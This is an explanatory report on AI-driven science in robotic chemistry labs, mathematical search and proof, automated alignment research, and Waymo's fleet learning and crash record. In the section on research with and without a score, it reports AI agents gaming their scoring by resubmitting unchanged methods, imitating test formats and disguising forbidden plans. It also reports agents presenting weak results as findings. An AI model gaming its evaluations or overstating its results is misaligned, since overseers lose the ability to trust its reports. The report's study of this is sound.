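Molecule.one had worked with OpenAI on a similar project a few months earlier, involving an existing reaction called Chan–Lam coupling. The reaction uses copper to attach ring-shaped molecules to other groups, but it often gives low yields with sulfonamides, which are common in drugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant.

Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. The robots work with millionths of a litre, and reactions can behave differently in larger vessels. Chemists repeated 14 representative reactions by hand at a larger scale, and the additive raised the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight. OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction* calls the finding an early result.

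OpenAI's project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks was closer to ordinary optimisation. It used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid mixture containing the working parts of cells, without growing living cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and a small change to one can alter how much protein it produces. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

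The system tested 36,000 mixtures over six months, R&D World reports. The ingredient cost of a standard test protein fell from a previously reported $698 per gram to $422, according to SynBioBeta. The amount of protein per litre also rose by 27%. If both figures use the same starting point, the mixture became about 24% cheaper per litre (0.60 × 1.27 ≈ 0.76), so cheaper ingredients and higher output contributed about equally to the saving.

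These savings are useful, but the project did not test GPT-5 against human researchers. The earlier record did not come from a human team that had the same equipment and could run 36,000 tests. A simpler optimisation program with the same laboratory might also have achieved much of the reduction. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the project's limitations as significant, and results for one protein may not carry over to others.

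### How much of the work people did

The companies describe their projects as autonomous or nearly so. The division of work was different in each.

| Project | What the AI system chose | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and Molecule.one | The topic, the chemical plan and most details of the experiments | Asked for new reagents and a one-pot method, adjusted the plan, found the incompatible materials and ran checks |
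| OpenAI and Molecule.one | The reaction to improve, the additive and the second round of tests | Wrote the prompts, corrected procedures, approved experiments, repeated reactions by hand and wrote the paper |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | The mixtures to test and the interpretation of results | Chose the goal and the test protein, and prepared reagents |

Reports disagree about whose idea it was to combine the steps in one vessel. Inc. Russia credits the AI, while IT之家 and UA.News report that the researchers had asked for this.

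The most valuable human contribution in these projects was probably the discovery of the incompatible materials, which raised the success rate from one in 384 in one round to 37 in 96 in another. The chemists identified the cause by examining the products. A program given only the record of which reactions had worked might eventually have detected that the one success lacked the incompatible pair, but a single success is weak evidence for any explanation. The researchers also found that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited, and chemists would need to catch such errors before anyone relied on its reasoning.

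### The disputed materials of the A-Lab

Automatic measurements can be wrong too, and a robotic laboratory may then learn from failed experiments as though they had succeeded. This possibility was central to a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure how the products scatter X-rays. Software compares the measurements with the pattern expected from the intended material, and the system plans another recipe if the match is poor.

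In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. They described the materials as novel. A more recent account by IT之家 gives 36 successes out of 57 targets.

Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the claimed materials and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new ones. They thought the software had often matched the X-ray patterns badly, and they objected that the predictions assumed perfectly ordered crystals. A program might predict a new material in which two metals occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement. In the real product, the metals may share the same positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered version for decades. The two versions can give similar X-ray patterns, so the software may report a discovery when the robots have made a familiar substance.

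Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, had answered early criticisms in December 2023. He accepted that a skilled person could analyse the measurements better than the A-Lab's software. But he defended the main result, arguing that the paper was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The A-Lab showed that robots could mix, heat and measure materials for 17 days with little help. Ceder's reply defends the word "novel" much less well, because that claim depends on the analysis he agreed people could do better. The dispute also concerns how the system learned, since it used its own analysis to decide whether a recipe had worked. If it records a failure as a success, it stops looking for a better recipe, and any model trained on its records may repeat the error.

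Another widely quoted claim about AI and new materials lacks reliable evidence. In 2025 MIT disavowed the paper behind it, a doctoral student's study of AI in a company's materials research, and said it had no confidence in the data.

### What sets the pace

Three sources place the main delay in the laboratory. Connor Coley, who studies automated chemistry, argues in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) that a shortage of ideas is not what holds back practical results, and that better design alone won't solve the problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck, while OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as iteration, the repeated cycle of testing and revising.

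An optimiser saves calendar time mainly by needing fewer rounds of experiments, because each round still takes as long as the chemistry does. Suppose a chemist takes 2 hours to choose a batch of reactions, which then take 24 hours to run and measure. A program that chooses instantly shortens each round from 26 hours to 24, a saving of about 8%. Choosing better reactions, so that half as many rounds are needed, halves the total time.

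In the DeepMind project, planning the first 384 experiments took half an hour, and results arrived eight days later. Stan Jastrzębski, one of Molecule.one's founders, hopes that an AI able to repeat such cycles tens of thousands of times might develop a kind of science unfamiliar to people. At eight days each, 10,000 cycles in a row would take about 219 years. Many laboratories could run cycles in parallel, but they couldn't plan one cycle using results from another that hadn't finished.

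Equipment also limits the number of attempts. Molecule.one (2025) reported in October that its laboratory had been running 12,000 reactions a week for a month, and had run over 200,000 in the previous year. The yearly total averages about 3,800 a week, roughly a third of the latest rate, partly because the laboratory was still expanding. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero played 12,000 games in under 11 minutes. Each extra robot requires money, space, materials and someone to repair it, whereas a program can be copied in seconds.

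Laboratories have to use some of these attempts to repeat reactions, because measured yields contain errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the true yields under two sets of conditions differ by 3 points. To make that difference twice as large as its own uncertainty, a laboratory has to run the reaction about 22 times under each set of conditions. Bayesian optimisation can decide which reactions are worth repeating, but it can't avoid the repeats when small differences matter. Repeating reactions doesn't correct errors that are the same every time. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, warns that yields in its tiny vessels tend to be lower than at larger scales, so averaging more of them would still underestimate the yield in a factory.

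Unreported failures mislead both people and programs. If a method works in 10 of 50 laboratories and only those 10 publish, a reader sees a perfect record for a method that failed in four out of five laboratories. Other chemists will waste time on it, and a model trained on the published papers will recommend it. Molecule.one says progress towards automated laboratories has been slow partly because failure rates are high and published conditions often don't work elsewhere.

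A robotic laboratory can record every failure with almost no extra effort, which is probably one of its largest advantages over people who keep separate notebooks. But Molecule.one's data set is a commercial asset, so its lessons reach every copy of Maria but may not reach chemists elsewhere. If competing companies keep their failures private, each will have to repeat many of the others' mistakes, even if it learns efficiently from its own.

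## Mathematics and algorithm design: answers that can be checked automatically

In parts of mathematics and computer science, a program can check a proposed answer in seconds, even when people have looked for that answer for decades. The result is about as certain as the score of a Go game, whereas chemists may wait days for a measurement that can be wrong. Fast, reliable checking favours a system that makes a great many attempts, as long as someone can write the checking program.

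### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, a user describes the goal in words and supplies a simple starting program, usually a poor solution. The user also supplies an evaluator, a separate program that scores each candidate. If the goal is to fit circles into a square with the largest possible total radius, the evaluator checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii.

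*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a system that shows a language model some programs from a database, and the model proposes changes to the code. The system runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them. The best correct programs go into the database, so a rare improvement can become the starting point for many later attempts.

A search that kept only the highest-scoring programs could settle too early on one approach, as the fully connected groups did in the data science competitions. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve keeps several separate populations of programs, or keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

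The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a freely available system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 test problems. The two systems may have had different amounts of computing power, so the result doesn't show which is better.

AlphaEvolve's searches don't change its language model's weights. Whatever is learned during a search is stored in the database and concerns one problem. AlphaEvolve therefore pools attempts without improving a shared model. But the finished program is a text file, so people and other machines can use it straight away, even if they don't understand why it works. Grandmasters, by contrast, had to learn AlphaZero's ideas through study before they could use them.

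### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, engineering and AI. If one matrix has the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and another has the rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*), the top right entry of their product is *af* + *bh*. Each of the four entries needs two multiplications, so the ordinary method uses eight.

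In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Two of his seven products are *a*(*f* − *h*) and (*a* + *b*)*h*, which add up to

*af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*

Each of these products also helps to form another entry, and reusing them saves a multiplication at the price of extra additions.

The saving matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A programmer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and then do the same within each block. Adding two large blocks takes far less work than multiplying them, so the number of multiplications determines how fast the work grows. A method that multiplies *k* × *k* matrices with *r* multiplications can multiply *n* × *n* matrices with about *n*^(log_*k* *r*) multiplications. The exponent is 3 for the ordinary method and about 2.807 for Strassen's. For 4 × 4 matrices,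 two rounds of Strassen's method need 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, while the ordinary method needs 64.

In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which treated the search for such methods as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes which products belong in which entry of the answer. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce the table to all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned the game with a neural network and a tree search, much as AlphaZero learned chess. Training changed the network's weights, which AlphaEvolve's searches do not, and one network learned to handle matrices of several sizes.

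AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, it reduced the count for 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, had reduced it to 95. They began with AlphaTensor's method and used their own program to transform it until they could remove a multiplication. Neither DeepMind nor the two mathematicians had reached 95 alone. The mathematicians could improve the method so quickly because DeepMind had published it in full.

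AlphaEvolve's best-known result, in 2025, was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications and works with complex numbers, which include all ordinary numbers. Its language model improved a program that searches for such methods numerically, and the program found this one. The next month Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed the method into one that needs only fractions.

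| Year | Found by | Size | Arithmetic | Multiplications | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2 × 2 | any | 7 | 8 |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 47 | 49 |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 96 | 98 |
| 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer | 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 95 | 96 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 4 × 4 | complex numbers | 48 | 49 |

A program can verify any of these methods exactly. For 4 × 4 matrices, it checks whether the proposed multiplications reproduce all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries in AlphaTensor's table.

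The practical gain is small for such a famous problem. For matrices with 4,096 rows, a programmer could apply the 4 × 4 method six times, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level would reduce the total number of multiplications by 1 − (48/49)^6, or about 12%. Extra additions and data movement could cancel much of that saving. The record also depends on what counts as a valid method. In 1970 Abraham Waksman needed only 46 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but his method assumes that *xy* = *yx*. This is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so his method doesn't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix.

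### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Success across many problems is less likely to be luck than a few successes on one famous problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. The system matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others. In DeepMind's original announcement, which covered more than 50 problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, so it fell short in about 5%.

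Matching a known result is weaker evidence of discovery than beating one, because the language model's training data may have included the known solution. For most of these problems, it is also easy to score a proposed example. One problem is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, and a program can check that none of them overlap. Ruling out 594 would require a separate proof.

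Setting up these searches also takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often noticed a missing constraint only after results started to arrive. A comparison that counted only AlphaEvolve's computing time would leave out this work.

### Unsolved problems from Paul Erdős

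A proof is harder to score than an arrangement of spheres because its steps can depend on one another in complicated ways. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, used Lean to test language models on unsolved problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, picked 68 of the 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). (A few are separate parts of one problem.) He roughly estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

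Each model had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, without internet access but with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

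Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
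| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts account for less than $6,000 of this, based on the costs in the table. Astra made 172 attempts at the other problems and solved none of them. A mathematician who could tell in advance which problems Astra could solve would save nearly all the money.

The requirement to use Lean makes the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library didn't yet include a theorem the proof relied on. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it couldn't formalise within the budget.

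The test has no human comparison group. Mathematicians had not solved any of the 68 problems, but nobody knows how many hours they had spent on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful chatbot service.

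The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, isn't a success rate, because one family may answer several questions and OpenAI left out results it thought minor. The company has not published the problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks it should, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Such a list would help other mathematicians judge the results.

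Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

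*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading, and there appears to be no published count of how many they have confirmed. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in number theory and Lean at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

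The model probably settled a large number of open questions within a few months, which no group of mathematicians of ordinary size could have done. But the exact number is unknown, and the figure of three hours of computing per result excludes the problems the model failed to solve and the time people will spend checking the results.

### Errors in the evaluator

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they include no negative numbers. If someone formalises a conjecture without allowing for this, the Lean version may be false for some small number, and a program could disprove it without showing anything about the original conjecture.

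In *Paper2Lean* (2026), AI agents translated research papers into Lean, and everything they produced passed Lean's checks. Experts then compared 494 items with the original papers and found that 21, about 4%, did not match. If the error is in the final theorem or in a definition it uses, Lean has verified a different result from the paper's. If the error is only in an intermediate step, the theorem still holds, but the written explanation may not describe the proof Lean checked.

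OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, may have that second problem. The company announced in September 2026 that its model had resolved a famous question about them. In October Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues, including Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, argued that parts of the written proof did not match the Lean version. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs.

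Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had in fact found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. The search was still useful because it found solutions that people had failed to pass on.

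Evaluators for numerical searches can have gaps. Suppose a problem asks for a curve that never falls below zero, and the evaluator tests the curve at 1,000 points. A program can get a high score with a curve that dips below zero between those points. The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to find such a gap, so the people who write the evaluator have to inspect the winning answers and tighten the test.

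### Results that people can use

Copies of a program can use a proved theorem without understanding it, but mathematicians usually want to know why it is true, because the reason may help with other problems. Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that OpenAI then published its own proof of the same conjecture four hours before Kogler posted his paper. Kogler considers his version much better.

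If each of the 372 families took two people ten days, the work would take 7,440 person-days, or about 30 years for one mathematician working 250 days a year. Many mathematicians could share it, and some proofs will need far less time, but others are hard even to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better.

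People can use programs for part of this reading. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searched 38 of the families for new lemmas, constructions and methods that might work elsewhere. The survey is a list of ideas worth checking, because it doesn't certify the proofs.

Someone also has to decide which problems are worth solving, because a proof checker can't judge whether a theorem is important or useful. Bloom did this for Epoch AI's test. It is less clear who chose OpenAI's problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the very specific questions it answered, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not reply to *Scientific American*'s question about this.

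Fast solutions may also make people less willing to share. Tao warned in September that even a rumour about someone's work can now attract a massive AI effort to solve the problem first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He feared that mathematicians would stop publishing promising directions. Steven Sivek, who belongs to an association of mathematicians critical of AI, told *Science* that people were already more reluctant to discuss unfinished work. These are reports from worried mathematicians, and nobody seems to have measured the change. If it is real, it would slow distributed learning and deprive future models of some of the ideas they learn from.

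### Research with and without a score

Most research has no proof checker. In two studies from the summer of 2026, AI agents worked on research tasks, which were scored automatically in one study but not in the other. Both studies used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why their results differed.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then posted the result and code to a shared forum, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

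Each test score measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that scored 40% on two tests and zero on a third would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore couldn't do well by improving on only one test.

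For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each behaviour, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

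Picking the best of 150 scores also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The methods did improve results on tests that the agents had never seen, so the gains were not just noise. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the processors they trained on, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

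Sharing seems to have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on one behaviour, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once. The agents learned through the forum and their saved notes, while their weights stayed fixed. They also tended to settle on the same approach, and 98% of the methods for one behaviour used the same basic technique. Requiring more novel methods gave better results on one behaviour and worse on another in a separate audit.

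The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, trying to get a higher score without a better method. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced the winning method, but the researchers needed monitors and hidden tests to be confident of that.

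In the other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model, and computing resources for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

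The agents did all the programming and ran the experiments without help. They also suggested directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Stronger models had appeared by autumn, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, nearly all the same failures occurred.

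Having a score is a plausible reason the outcomes differed. Chen's agents could discard a bad method after half an hour, and the people who chose the tests had already decided what counted as progress. The studies also differed in the number of agents, the time available and the difficulty of the questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

Another problem was how Kirgis's agents responded to the feedback they did get. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

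## Driving: a shared fleet and millions of separate drivers

Driving has nothing like a proof checker. A crash is easy to score, but most bad driving causes no immediate damage, and a mistake can injure someone who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Most people learn separately, first from an instructor and then from their own driving. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, trains one driving system and installs it in every car in its fleet. The cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

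### How one lesson reaches every car

Suppose another vehicle cuts across three lanes in front of a Waymo car, which avoids a crash but brakes later than it should. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company learns from such events. A program called the Critic searches records of the fleet's driving and flags the late braking. Waymo then generates better responses to the same event and trains the system on them. It tests the retrained system in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. If a safety review finds no unreasonable risk, Waymo releases the new software to the fleet.

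Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes closed-loop simulations, in which other vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves. These test the new response better than replaying the recording would, because recorded traffic can't react to the car. With the simulator Waymo (2026) announced in February, engineers can also change the car's route, the weather, the road layout and what other road users do, so one near miss can supply many practice drives.

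The models that learn these lessons are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate them, and the smaller models drive the cars. A separate program in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also keeps detailed maps, so it can share a lesson about one street with every car without changing how the cars drive elsewhere.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework", but the company built the driving system, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model. If that model misrepresents a situation, the car may handle it badly, the simulator may leave it out and the Critic may miss it. Complaints from passengers and residents, which Waymo also uses, are a more independent check. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives figures for how many flagged events lead to a change, or how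 long a change usually takes.

### What people pass on after a near miss

A driver who nearly hits a cyclist while turning learns to look over their shoulder and may tell friends or family, but nobody writes it down. Strangers benefit only if the lesson shapes driving courses, the law or road design, which usually takes many crashes and several years.

These routes are slow, but they can be very effective. A safer junction protects everyone who uses it, including drivers who have learned nothing. The rule that drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights is also a shared lesson, and the lights remind each driver of it when it applies.

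Officials learn mostly from crashes reported to the police. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Near misses are recorded even less often.

People need little practice, though. A learner driver has spent years watching objects move, and can guess what a child at the kerb or a driver who waves is about to do. With that background, most people learn to drive in tens of hours. Fifty hours at an average of 25 miles an hour is 1,250 miles. Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, 14 years after the project began.

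The fleet's advantage therefore probably comes from keeping and copying lessons rather than from learning more per mile. A new Waymo car starts with everything the fleet has learned, while each new human driver has to practise from the beginning.

### Seventeen years and 271 million miles

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026 the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles in these cities without a human driver, according to Waymo.

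People in the United States drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. At that rate, they would cover the fleet's total mileage in about 45 minutes. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week after its fleet had covered about 170 million miles. At that pace, people drive roughly 15,000 miles for every mile the fleet drives. If people and the fleet learned equally from each mile, people would keep up by sharing one lesson in 15,000.

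However, no individual driver comes close to the fleet's mileage. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so the fleet has driven about as far as 450 such drivers combined.

### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties. It counts crashes regardless of fault and leaves out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense areas, it weights each part of a county by how much Waymo's cars drive there.

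| Outcome, all five cities | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, as if the human rate were known exactly. The figure for serious injuries depends on just three crashes, and Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately.

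The human injury rate includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. They were in 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. Careful driving can prevent most collisions at intersections, but it does less to stop an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind.

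Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's authorship matters most for choices such as which outcomes to compare and how to adjust the human crash rate. It matters less for the crash counts, because federal rules require the company to report any crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo also publishes the data, so others can repeat its calculations.

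The best independent check is the IIHS study, which covered 2021 to 2024. Its researchers went through the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

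| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human rate | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 and 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | 0.67 and 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 and 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 and 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
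| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 and 6.44 | −87% | – |

The last two columns cover different crashes and years, so they needn't agree, but the gap in San Francisco is large. Waymo's weighting probably raises the human rate there, and its cars may avoid injuries better than they avoid minor damage. The IIHS figure for Austin comes from a small sample. The institute also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because companies aren't required to report it. Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

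Both studies compare Waymo with the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard, but researchers don't know how many miles such people drive. The age of the cars people drive explains little of the difference. In an insurance-claims study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the fleet had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

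Waymo's figures also suggest that the fleet has improved. An earlier count shows 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. That leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million, while the human comparison rate hardly changed. A drop this large would rarely happen by chance. Better software is the most likely explanation, although changes in where the cars drive or how Waymo counts crashes may have contributed.

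### A fault in every car

An update can spread a new fault as widely as a new skill. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes such a case. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. After the update, but not before it, the feature could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

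All 3,067 driving systems in the recall had the fault. The first known case came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent a fix to every car between 5 and 17 November. The last car received it eight weeks after the first known case and less than two weeks after distribution began. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a single incident near a bus. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. One person making the same mistake would be much weaker evidence about other drivers.

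The violations continued after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January Austin's school district had recorded 23 since the start of the school year, including some after the December recall.

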